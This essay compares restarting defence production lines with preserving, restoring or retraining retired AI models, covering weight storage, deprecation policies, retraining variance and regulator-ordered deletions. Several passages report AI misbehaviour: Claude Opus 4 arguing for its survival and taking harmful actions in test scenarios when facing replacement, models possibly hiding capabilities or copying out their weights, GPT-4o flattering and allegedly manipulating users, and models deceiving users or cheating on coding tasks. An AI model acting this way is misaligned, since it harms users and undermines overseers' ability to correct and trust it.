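Britain resumed submarine production after a gap, with its Astute-class attack submarines. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness received its last order for the previous class, the missile-carrying Vanguards, in 1992, and its first order for the Astutes in 1997. Its workforce, once more than 10,000, shrank to around 3,000. By 2003 the project was in such difficulty that the Ministry of Defence agreed to add about £430 million and the builder, BAE Systems, agreed to absorb a further £250 million. Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, sent experienced people to help. The Royal Navy commissioned HMS Astute in 2010, about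 five years after it was originally due to enter service.

It is uncertain how much of this the gap caused. John Schank and colleagues, who studied the programme for RAND in 2011, treated the loss of experienced designers and builders as a major cause. But the yard was also adopting new computer-aided design software, and the ministry had cut its own technical staff and passed more responsibility to the contractor. The gap affected some trades more than others. The yard was still completing the last Vanguard when it signed the Astute contract, so the people who fit out and test submarines had work, while designers had been short of it for years.

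### What restarts have cost

*Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993), a RAND study for the Pentagon, offers a broader comparison, using contractors' records from 11 American aircraft and missile programmes. Manufacturers had stopped and restarted production in seven of the programmes and had drawn up restart proposals for three more. For the remaining programme, the contractor described only what a shutdown involved.

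On average, the first unit after a restart took 52 percent of the production labour of the original first unit, with a range from 29 to 82 percent. Engineering restarted at about 29 percent and tooling at about 40 percent. Workers were typically back at about the eleventh unit on the original learning curve, although in some cases they had built hundreds. They also improved more slowly the second time. Each doubling of output cut production labour by 12 percent on average, compared with 20 percent in the original run.

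So these firms lost a good deal of know-how, but much less than the steepest estimate of forgetting implies. If λ were 0.75, a two-year stop would multiply unit cost by nine. The L-1011 that took the least labour to build needed a sixth as much as the first. With a ninefold increase, the restarted aircraft would have needed more labour than the first. Birkler compared 37 pairs of learning curves for different kinds of labour, and in every pair the restart curve started lower than the original had.

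The length of the gap in production made little difference to the labour needed per aircraft once production resumed, although longer gaps did seem to raise the one-off costs of restarting. At a RAND workshop in March 1992, contractors agreed that a firm loses know-how only in the first year or two after production stops.

A constant λ, by contrast, implies that the stock keeps shrinking forever. The formula probably describes a slowdown better than a long closure, because once the old crew has dispersed, the firm has little more know-how to lose. What remains is in drawings, tools and established methods, which last longer than a team.

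The one-off labour and time needed to restart production were also moderate. For the C-5 transport and the S-3 submarine hunter, the two aircraft with separate figures, one-off labour was between 5 and 11 percent of the original amount. Restarted programmes took about three years from contract to first delivery, roughly a year less than the originals. But the S-3 figures come from proposals, and the contractor had a reason to keep them low to win the work.

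The sample also leaves out the hardest cases. Birkler had no examples in which the original manufacturer had disappeared, and warned that a restart might be less practical if a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed. The manufacturers of the C-5 and the S-3 never stopped work completely, because they kept making spare parts and doing maintenance while production was stopped.

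Birkler mainly recommended what the study calls smart shutdown, which means closing a line on the assumption that entirely new people will one day have to reopen it. Contractors helped draw up a list of about 40 things worth keeping, from test procedures and supplier lists to software source code. Of the 26 they judged essential, only the assembly tools, master gauges and unique machine tools were at all expensive to store, because they were bulky. The study also advised filming the work on the shop floor and interviewing key staff to capture some of what the drawings omit.

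Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money to keep special tools from the B-1A bomber programme, which had stopped before reaching full production. The company estimated that this saved about $1 billion when the B-1B went ahead. If that estimate is roughly right, storing the tools would have been worthwhile even with a 1 percent chance of a restart.

Few firms had a reason to do the same. They could not charge the storage to a current contract, and some preferred to make sure an old line could never reopen and compete with a new product. Birkler therefore wanted the Pentagon to pay, but only for systems it might need again. In a trial screening of 115 weapon systems, about 30 percent remained candidates.

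### Pricing the choice for the F-22

As production of the F-22 fighter neared its end, the US Air Force asked what the alternatives to closing the line would cost. *Ending F-22A Production* (RAND, 2010) compared a permanent shutdown with three ways of building another 75 aircraft. One of these, "warm" production, meant building only five a year for three years to keep the line open until there was money to speed up again. The figures are in 2008 dollars.

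| Option | One-off costs of pausing, restarting and finally closing | Cost per aircraft, excluding wider support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close permanently | $79 million | none built | $0.4 billion |
| Continue at about 20 a year | $79 million | $139 million | $13.0 billion |
| Keep the line warm, then speed up | $111 million | $154 million | $16.0 billion |
| Stop for two years, then restart | $513 million | $179 million | $17.0 billion |

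Stopping and restarting cost $4 billion more than carrying on, or about 31 percent. Restart tasks such as storing tools, rehiring people and requalifying suppliers account for only about $430 million of this. About $3 billion came from the aircraft being more expensive to build. Lost learning was part of the reason, but RAND also assumed that the restarted line would build only 5 aircraft in its first year and 10 in its second. Small batches are inefficient even when workers have forgotten nothing.

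That inefficiency also explains why keeping the line warm would save only $1 billion compared with a complete stop. It would preserve the workforce's experience and avoid most of the one-off costs, but the Air Force would be paying to run a factory designed for 20 aircraft a year while receiving only five.

All three production totals assume that the Air Force would eventually buy the 75 aircraft. If it never wanted them, closing the line was by far the cheapest choice. Most of the $0.4 billion in the table was support for the existing fleet, which the Air Force would have had to pay for anyway.

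The cost of supplier problems was harder to estimate. RAND asked the main contractors how a two-year production gap would affect their suppliers, because the airframe contractors did not want it to question the suppliers directly. The main contractors expected few suppliers to go out of business, but thought about 20 percent were at high risk of some problem that might make them unavailable. The most common worries were about facilities and skilled workers, particularly workers with security clearances. A supplier can lose the ability to make a part even if the company that assembles the aircraft keeps its own line in working order.

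The Defense Department decided in April 2009 to end F-22 production, and the Air Force bought 187 aircraft in all. RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (Graser, Brancato and colleagues, 2011) found that keeping every government-owned tool unique to the F-22, rather than only some of them, would cost just $17 million more at the outset and very little more each year.

Restarting production later would still have been expensive, despite the low cost of storage. TWZ's *Here's the F-22 Production Restart Study the USAF Has Kept Secret* (2018) disclosed an Air Force estimate that building another 194 aircraft would require $9.869 billion in start-up costs (in 2016 dollars), excluding the cost of the aircraft themselves. That is about $51 million per aircraft, compared with one-off costs of roughly $7 million per aircraft for the two-year pause that RAND had priced.

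The two estimates differ in scope, so the increase does not measure forgetting. But Birkler had found that long gaps raise one-off costs more than labour per aircraft, and RAND had warned in 2010 that even after two years some parts would be obsolete and some suppliers would have switched their factories to other work. The Air Force did not reopen the line.

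## Can a retired model be brought back if its weights are kept?

The US Air Force could cheaply store the tools for building the F-22, but it could not keep the workers and suppliers needed to use them. A developer that keeps a retired model's weights is in a much better position because it has stored the finished product. However, it needs more than the weights to run the model.

Storing the weights is the cheap part of keeping a model usable. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation*, a blog post about AI welfare, estimates that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs under $100 a year. The blogger got the figure by asking three chatbots, but it is plausible for a two-terabyte file. The owner should also keep copies in more than one place and, if it encrypts them, keep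 the keys safe, because the copies would be useless without them.

### What else a restart needs

To use stored weights, a developer has to know the model's architecture (how its nodes connect) and have code that runs the calculations.

| Component | What it does | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | They don't, as long as one good copy survives |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model was trained on | It doesn't, but the model produces nonsense with the wrong one |
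| Inference code | Loads the weights and does the calculations | Engineers rewrite it for newer models |
| Chips | Run the code | They wear out, and their replacements may need different code |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The text survives, but may mention dates and tools that are out of date |
| Tools | Let the model search the web or run programs | Outside services change or close |
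| Safety filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | People find new ways around them |
| Staff | Know the settings and workarounds | They leave or forget |

Maintaining the inference code probably takes the most work. A developer's models share much of this code, and engineers change it all the time. While an old model is in service, they have to either check that each change still works with it or maintain a separate copy of the old code. They can stop once the model is retired. A developer can store the old code in a container, a package that bundles a program with the other software it depends on. This helps, but the chips can still wear out, and engineers may later discover security flaws in the stored software.

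The way customers send requests changes too. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, from the newest version of its API. If Anthropic restored an old model and offered it only through that version, a customer's old program could fail with an error because it set the temperature. Upkeep can also decline before a model is retired. In early 2026 Anthropic warned that deprecated models, which are still running, are "likely to be less reliable than active models".

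These are ordinary engineering problems, much less serious than uninvention. Code is explicit knowledge, so engineers who know the architecture can rewrite any missing part. If the developer stored a few thousand test questions with the original model's answers, the engineers can check their work by giving the restored model the same questions. The engineers who remade Fogbank had historical records but had lost track of an important impurity. With a stored model, such details are already in the weights, even if nobody thought to write them down.

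### Same weights, different behaviour

A restored model can still differ from the one that users remember. Different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently, and when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which may then change the rest of the answer. Most users would not notice, but it would matter to a researcher trying to reproduce an old result exactly. Storing the weights at lower precision to save money will change the behaviour more.

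The software around the model can make a bigger difference. In September 2025, users who had chosen OpenAI's GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional or sensitive messages with another model, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI said this was a safety measure. Someone who brings back an old model may well want similar safeguards, since people will have found new ways to misuse it while it was in storage. But each added safeguard makes the service less like the original.

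A model name can also cover several versions. Campaigners who want GPT-4o back ask for the March 2025 version. OpenAI still offers developers two GPT-4o versions until January 2027, but they date from August and November 2024. To restore "GPT-4o", OpenAI would have to decide which version people mean and still have its weights.

Withdrawn models have so far been restored quickly, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a model could be brought back after a long time in storage. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it within days. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the US government had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 pulled in June 2026. By December, Anthropic listed it as active. In both cases the software, chips and staff were still in place.

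No developer appears to have published an account of restarting a large model after years in storage. The best evidence that old weights can run on new machines comes from models that anyone can download. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, and programmers outside the company still maintain code that runs it on current hardware. However, GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards and popular for teaching, so volunteers have always had a reason to keep its code working, while a model in a company's archive has no outside volunteers to do this.

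### What Anthropic has promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models, and of any model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for as long as the company exists. It did not name anyone to look after the archive after that. It also promised to produce a report on each model when it retires the model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. The commitment does not mention the inference code or the old system prompts. Anthropic says it wants to be able to make past models available again, which would be harder without that code and those prompts.

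Anthropic gave four reasons for treating retirement as a cost. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers lose the chance to study old models beside new ones. Most speculatively, it said, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The fourth reason is safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if their weights are kept.

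It presented no test of whether the promise has this effect. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own deprecation and newer ones much less so. This difference may not be due to Anthropic's policy, since the newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company, and objects to retiring models at all.

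Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, objects to Anthropic's safety reason in *On model weight preservation*. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, they should not have built and deployed that AI in the first place. This is a fair criticism of the decisions that created the risk, but it is less useful to a developer that has already deployed such a model and can lower the risk a little by keeping the weights, for the price of a hard drive.

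Anthropic calls preservation a "small and low-cost first step" but finds serving old models expensive. To answer promptly, even a rarely used model needs chips with its weights already loaded, so each extra model adds roughly the same burden. A developer could load old models only on request, which would tie up fewer chips but make users wait, and engineers would still have to keep the software working. Cost alone can therefore keep a model in storage indefinitely.

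Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic released it in March 2024, announced its retirement in June 2025 and retired it on 5 January 2026. But it kept the model available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers who applied for access, which it said it would grant liberally. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic chose this model because many users and researchers found its character compelling.

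In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to publish weekly essays by the model for at least three months, reviewing them beforehand but not editing them. It acknowledged that a model's answers in such interviews can depend on the setting and on how much the model trusts the company. In a pilot interview before its retirement, Claude Sonnet 3.6 had been broadly neutral about being retired and had asked for more support for users who would miss a particular model. Anthropic published a support page in response. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that critics find it increasingly hard to tell real philosophical caution from marketing.

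Opus 3 is weak evidence about whether a retired model can be restarted, because Anthropic never took it offline. Anthropic made no commitment to keep other models available, and it retired seven more versions from its API between February and the end of November 2026. On its deprecation page, it still describes making past models publicly available again as a hope.

### What other developers have said

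OpenAI has published no comparable promise. Its deprecation policy covers notice periods and replacements but not what happens to the weights. OpenAI (2026) did not mention the weights either when it announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, which it justified by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. On OpenAI's forum, one developer asked in *Developer api/concern gpt-4* whether the company keeps retired weights in cold storage or deletes them permanently. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported that the company had not responded by mid-October.

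OpenAI probably keeps the weights of some retired models. It could not offer developers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date if it had already deleted the weights. It also faces lawsuits over GPT-4o's behavior, and parties to American lawsuits generally have to preserve relevant evidence, which might include the model. But these are inferences, and neither is a commitment to keep the weights long term.

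Google Cloud describes its retired models as "permanently deactivated", which means customers can no longer use them. Google says nothing about the weights in its lifecycle policy, so it is unclear whether it has kept a copy. By contrast, Jiang reports in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* that xAI put the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, online in 2025 and said Grok 3 would follow within six months.

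Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* says that retired models are almost never deleted. That may well be right, since storage is cheap, but the only preservation promise the article cites is Anthropic's.

### Should anyone keep a dangerous model?

Häggström argues that a developer should destroy a model's weights if the model is dangerous enough. Developers test their models before release, but he regards these tests as close to worthless, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do. People have also kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. A developer might therefore find, some time after deployment, that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. It would have to stop the model at once, but if it kept the weights, criminals or a hostile state could steal them, or the model itself or a related one could copy them out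 of the developer's systems. Häggström thinks such a case is plausible, so he concludes that Anthropic should never have made a blanket promise to keep weights.

Developers already hold models that they consider too risky to release. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Unless OpenAI deletes the weights, it has to guard them for as long as they would be dangerous if someone else obtained them.

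A reader of Häggström's post suggested a compromise in which the weights are moved to a secure site with no network connection, safety researchers study them there for a while, and a date is set for permanent deletion. This addresses much of the danger, because a model that isn't running cannot copy itself, and its weights can be kept on a few encrypted drives in a vault instead of in the memory of many networked machines. Researchers could find out why the tests missed the dangerous ability and use the model to check whether better tests would have caught it.

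The compromise leaves some risk. Insiders can steal drives, and researchers have to run the model to study it. When the deletion date arrives, somebody will probably want to run another experiment, and the owner can always postpone the date. Deleting the weights immediately is safer in all these respects, provided that no copy has already escaped. But deletion can't be undone, and it doesn't prevent staff who know how to make another such model from doing so.

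Whether to keep a model's weights depends on how bad the worst misuse would be and how good the owner's security is. A stolen model also adds less danger once other developers have released models with the same ability. Keeping the weights is easy to justify for most misbehaving systems, such as one that flatters users or cheats on coding tasks, because their theft would be more a commercial loss than a catastrophe. For a model that could help kill very large numbers of people, Häggström is probably right that no promise made in advance should prevent its destruction.

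Meditations on Digital Minds finds his concern fairly compelling, but considers the reply that an unbreakable promise might make it easier to strike deals with a misaligned AI, because the AI would know that cooperating could not lead to the deletion of its weights. The blogger doubts that anyone would believe such a promise, and thinks one with explicit safety exceptions would be more credible. Anthropic's commitment, as published, has no such exceptions.

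### Does storage help the model?

The same blogger questions whether stored weights do much for a model's own welfare, even if models can have welfare. If you learned that someone would use your DNA after your death to create people who lead happy lives, you would not expect to wake up as one of them, or accept their happiness as compensation for your own suffering. Stored weights might be of equally little use to the model.

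Unlike a person's DNA, a model's weights contain its psychology. The blogger replies that even if a distant galaxy held a perfect double of you, with your mind as well as your genes, the double's survival would not be yours.

The thing with interests may be the model as it runs on particular chips. Helping it survive would then mean keeping all those chips, which the three chatbots estimated would cost at least a million times as much as storing one copy. Or it may be a single conversation, which can pass through several machines and which an archived file would not preserve either. The blogger allows that a copy might continue the life of whatever it was copied from, in which case storage could help, but considers this far from certain.

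This argument also weakens Anthropic's safety reason for keeping weights, because a capable model could follow it and not be reassured by the archive. The blogger suggests asking models about this in their retirement interviews. When the blogger asked informally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly.

Doubts about whether a restored copy is the same individual as the original do not affect the knowledge in the weights. If the copy gives the same answers, users and researchers can learn from it whatever they could have learned from the original.

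### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can later remove its download page or change the licence for future versions, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, which are complete and run without its servers. According to Tom's Guide, users have also made thousands of altered versions of models such as Meta's Llama, some small enough to run on a laptop or a phone.

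Publishing a model's weights is the most durable way to preserve it, since the model can then outlive the company that made it. Some of GPT-4o's admirers want its weights for this reason. One of them compared the request to keeping the finished dish without asking for the recipe. The coalition also argues that publication would be safe, because OpenAI's 2024 assessment rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action.

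Those ratings leave out the harm GPT-4o became best known for. In April 2025 an update made it flatter users so much that it praised even clearly dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which it could do because all ChatGPT users relied on its servers. Seven lawsuits filed that November allege that GPT-4o emotionally manipulated users over long conversations. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could have warned people about such problems and offered a better version, but anyone who preferred the old one could have kept using it.

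## Can a model be rebuilt if its weights are gone?

If a model's owner deletes every copy of the weights, and nobody else has downloaded them, the only way to rebuild the model is to train again. Developers cannot reliably recover the same model this way, with its tone, its blind spots and its answer to any given question, even if they have the complete training recipe. But they routinely recover the same capability by training a model that does the old one's work at least as well, and the new model is usually better and cheaper.

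### Training the same model twice

Training is a calculation, so in principle a developer can repeat it exactly. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran one small training job five times on the same setup, and all five runs matched bit for bit.

Full-size runs are much harder to repeat. Before training, the software fills the weights with random numbers and randomly shuffles the examples. Both steps depend on a number called the seed, which is easy to record. Rounding differences between chips are more of a problem. They can arise even when engineers only divide the work differently, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Large runs also break down, and engineers restart them from a saved point, sometimes with new settings.

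The data may have changed too. A developer that kept the exact files can reuse them, but a fresh crawl of the web will miss pages that have disappeared and pick up new ones. Post-training often adds human judgement. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors compared the model's answers, and they agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI could reuse their saved rankings, but new contractors ranking a new model's answers would not reproduce them.

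Tiny differences early in training can grow into large ones. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly trained a network, made two copies, altered one slightly and then trained both in exactly the same way. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change later in training was not.

Two models can have different weights and still behave alike, so comparing their answers is more useful than comparing their weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Models of the same size mostly got similar scores, but they often chose different answers to the same question. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in error during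 training.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares repeated training runs of the same models with different random seeds. The runs came to similar predictions for common words and for function words such as "the". For rare words, their predictions ended up further apart than before training began. Larger models slowly became more alike again late in training, but the smallest never did. This fits some engineers' view that big models trained for long enough on the same data end up much the same. But the largest model in the comparison had 410 million weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models have now, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

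Pre-training runs that differ only in their seeds can reach nearly the same average score. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three such runs averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a set of standard tests. Later stages of training can be less predictable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one fine-tuning recipe. Two scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, although all three models reasoned in Greek every time, as intended. A run can also fail outright. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only by seed broke down after the researchers deliberately added junk to the training data. None of their 20 runs on clean data failed.

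Feng and colleagues' main experiment is the most relevant to a misbehaving model. They trained a small model on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, but this training rewarded only correct solutions. They then measured how often it solved the puzzle and how often it admitted failure when it didn't solve it.

| What differed between runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
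|---|---|---|
| Nothing (5 runs) | identical | identical |
| Random seed (20 runs) | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| Only the rounding of the arithmetic (6 runs) | 33–46% | 19–85% |
| Only the randomness in the second half of training (10 runs, the widest of eight such tests) | varied much less than admissions | 11–88% |

A company that lost one of these models and retrained it would get a model that solved puzzles about as well, but it could not predict whether the new one would be candid about its mistakes. Candor still varied among models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, though success rates also varied more at those sizes.

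The differences seem to arise where training leaves a behaviour unspecified. The researchers also taught models to begin some answers with "Thanks for the question." When no rule determined which answers should include the phrase, later training left it in anywhere from none to 90 percent of them. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 final models followed the rule perfectly. Feng and colleagues could also make admissions of failure more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed attempts. So retraining should restore traits that a developer deliberately instilled much more reliably than traits that nobody specified. A personality that users have grown fond of may well include some of these unspecified traits.

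If a developer deletes a model that deceived its users and then repeats its training, the new version may have the same fault, lack it or have a different one. Customers might welcome the chance of an improvement, but an investigator who wanted to know why the original deceived its users would have lost the evidence, and retraining could not recover it.

A developer that kept records of the old model's conversations can also train a new model to imitate them, a method called distillation. This can recover much of the old model's style and many of its abilities, but the records don't show how the old model would have behaved in situations they don't cover.

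### What it took to match GPT-3

Recovering a capability is a different task, and outsiders have done it without the original weights or data. OpenAI described GPT-3, then an unusually large language model, in May 2020 but kept its weights private. Developers who wanted to build something similar had the published paper and their own staff's knowledge, much as the Soviet team had Fuchs's description of the bomb.

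DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by Google, had a larger model called Gopher by December 2020, about seven months after GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of GPT-3, in May 2022. On average, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on tests that gave the model no worked examples and scored somewhat lower on tests that included them.

*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) examines how GPT-3-like models spread and what slowed other developers down. The main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people with the necessary expertise. The paper estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT. Including experiments and failed attempts, the estimates are $49 million and $6 million, though GPT-3's total could plausibly have been anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. GPT-3's core team had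 25 people and OPT's had 11.

Meta's smaller team spent perhaps an eighth as much to reproduce most of the original model, whereas the British and Soviet attempts to copy the atomic bomb took longer than the original project. Part of the difference is that Meta could use better chips and two years of open research.

The two-year gap between GPT-3 and OPT doesn't measure how long relearning takes. DeepMind waited a year to publish its work on Gopher, and few companies with the means to match GPT-3 wanted to give the result away. A shortage of computing power can also cause delays, just as a shortage of nuclear material can delay a weapons program. A team may know how to train a model and still have to wait for chips.

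Meta also published its engineers' logbook from training OPT, with details that scientific papers rarely include. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier saved point and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the weights. They had to judge when to step in and how far back to go.

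A logbook makes some of this judgement explicit. A newcomer can learn from it that instability is normal and which remedies worked, but not which remedy will work on a different model. The record of improvised changes also shows why nobody could reproduce OPT exactly from a simple list of settings.

### Hundreds of people, then perhaps ten

In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who helped build GPT-4.5. Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with what the company now knew. Alex Paino, who led machine learning for GPT-4.5's pre-training, thought it would probably take five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on the conversation.

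This was an off-the-cuff estimate, and OpenAI has not tested it by assigning ten people to the job. It also assumes that those people work at OpenAI, with its data, chips and training software. Ten experts who left the company might not be able to do the same, because they would lack the infrastructure that hundreds of colleagues built and maintain. Still, the estimate suggests that know-how accumulates at a busy developer. Most of what was hard about GPT-4 had become routine within about two years of its release.

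One reason is that the staff kept practising on harder problems. *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and hardware as GPT-4. Engineers had to rebuild the system for the larger model, and their improvements made smaller models easier to train. Daniel Selsam, another participant, gave the simpler reason that knowing something is possible is a huge advantage. MacKenzie and Spinardi made the same point about later bomb-makers.

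The conversation also contains good evidence that training involves tacit knowledge. The team began planning about a year before the run, started it with many problems unsolved and made changes during it, some of which helped more than anyone had expected. They judged whether the run was going well from noisy measurements, which one of them compared to "reading tea leaves". Weapons designers probably make a similar kind of judgement when they decide which parts of a computer program to trust, but OpenAI's staff can test theirs against a new run whenever the company can spare the chips.

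If its experienced staff all left at once, a developer might struggle for a while to rebuild a model, even with excellent records. But several competing companies have people with the same skills, and the cost of matching an old result falls every year, even if no one remembers how the original team did it.

The clearest figures for the fall in training costs come from an old and very small model, GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported in early 2026 that his public training code could produce a model as good as GPT-2 in about three hours for about $73. He estimated that the original had cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 in 2019, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. The decline comes partly from better chips and partly from better data and methods.

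Comparisons for larger models are rougher. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. V3 is comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out research, staff and failed experiments, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. Even so, a developer that lost a two-year-old model would rarely have to pay the original price to get an equivalent.

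### What an old version is worth

Even a cheap rebuild may not be worth doing if customers have moved to other models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly customers move, using sales on OpenRouter. This marketplace sells access to models from nearly every major developer, and a buyer can switch models by changing one line of text.

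They used archived copies of the site to reconstruct weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. For each version, they multiplied the amount of text it processed by its listed price, then calculated its share of all paid revenue on the site that week. They counted time from four weeks after each version's launch, to give buyers time to adopt it.

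Among versions that were near the top in capability at launch, the median one lost half its share in the next twelve weeks and 96 percent after a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how the researchers modelled buyers' choices. In early 2025, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 percent of paid revenue on the site, but it lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

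The 96 percent is a fall in market share, not in income. The market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version with a much smaller share could still earn a similar amount. Among leading versions still on sale a year later, the median one earned only 8 percent less. But OpenRouter grew faster than the big developers. Using OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue growth instead, the fall in income would be between 67 and 78 percent.

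Most buyers have left a version by the time developers retire it. The median retirement notice came 11 months after release, when the version had 2.5 percent of its peak share and had made 88 percent of its lifetime earnings on the site. At shutdown, after a median of 16 months, it had about 1 percent of its peak share. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 percent a year, so customers who needed only the capability could buy it elsewhere for much less.

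OpenRouter's buyers are mostly software developers who can switch models easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and they probably switch more slowly because they have to test a replacement first. The speed of switching also depends on the task. Leading versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but took about seven months to lose half their share of role-play, and their share of translation didn't decline over the period measured. Revenue also doesn't measure an old model's value to a historian or a safety researcher, who may want it because it is old.

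Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model version from the capability its developer carries into the next version, which includes data, methods, infrastructure and partly trained models. They estimated how long this carried-over capability lasts from 47 occasions when a developer's new release improved its position relative to the five leading developers. On average, the developer's advantage shrank from 0.51 to 0.33 after six months and to 0.20 after twelve, measured relative to the normal spread of capability between models.

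The summary estimate is a loss of 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year. A loss of x log points leaves a fraction e^(−x), so between 50 and 61 percent of the advantage remains after a year, while a version keeps only about 4 percent of its market share. The estimate is uncertain. One version of it has a 90 percent interval from 0.17 to 1.42, which would leave anything from 24 to 84 percent, and comparing only the first and last months gives a steeper fall than the summary estimate.

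In Benkard's preferred estimate for the L-1011, 61 percent of experience also remained after a year, but the match is a coincidence. Benkard measured how much experience a workforce lost, while Zhang and colleagues measured how fast rivals caught up. A developer's lead would have shrunk even if its staff had forgotten nothing.

These results imply that very little commercial value is lost in a planned retirement, even if the developer deletes the version. The more durable asset stays with the staff and in the files, provided that the developer continues its research. An emergency shutdown can come soon after launch, but even then the value at risk is limited. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the median version with private weights earns, over its whole life, about five months' revenue at the rate it reaches four weeks after launch.

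Developers often build several versions of a model on one pre-trained base. Deleting that base or its training data could be a far greater loss than deleting a single version, because developers would also lose part of what they need to build the next one.

### When a regulator orders deletion

Some companies have had to delete their models. In January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the maker of the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos.

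By then Everalbum had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision. It told reporters that its latest face-recognition model, launched in September 2020, used no data from Ever's customers. If so, the company had replaced the old models before the order required it to destroy them.

The FTC made similar demands of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022, over data its weight-loss app had collected from children. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition models built from customers' images, and banned it from using the technology for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had stopped using its system in 2020, so the case reveals little about how disruptive it would be to lose a model in daily use. None of these companies appears to have published the cost of rebuilding what it deleted.

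Unlike an ordinary deletion, these orders usually cover the training data as well as the weights. A company that destroys only the weights can repeat the original training. If it must also destroy the data, it has to collect new data lawfully, and the resulting model will be different even if it does the same job. The FTC requires this to take away what the company gained from misusing people's data. It does not necessarily object to the company having face recognition.

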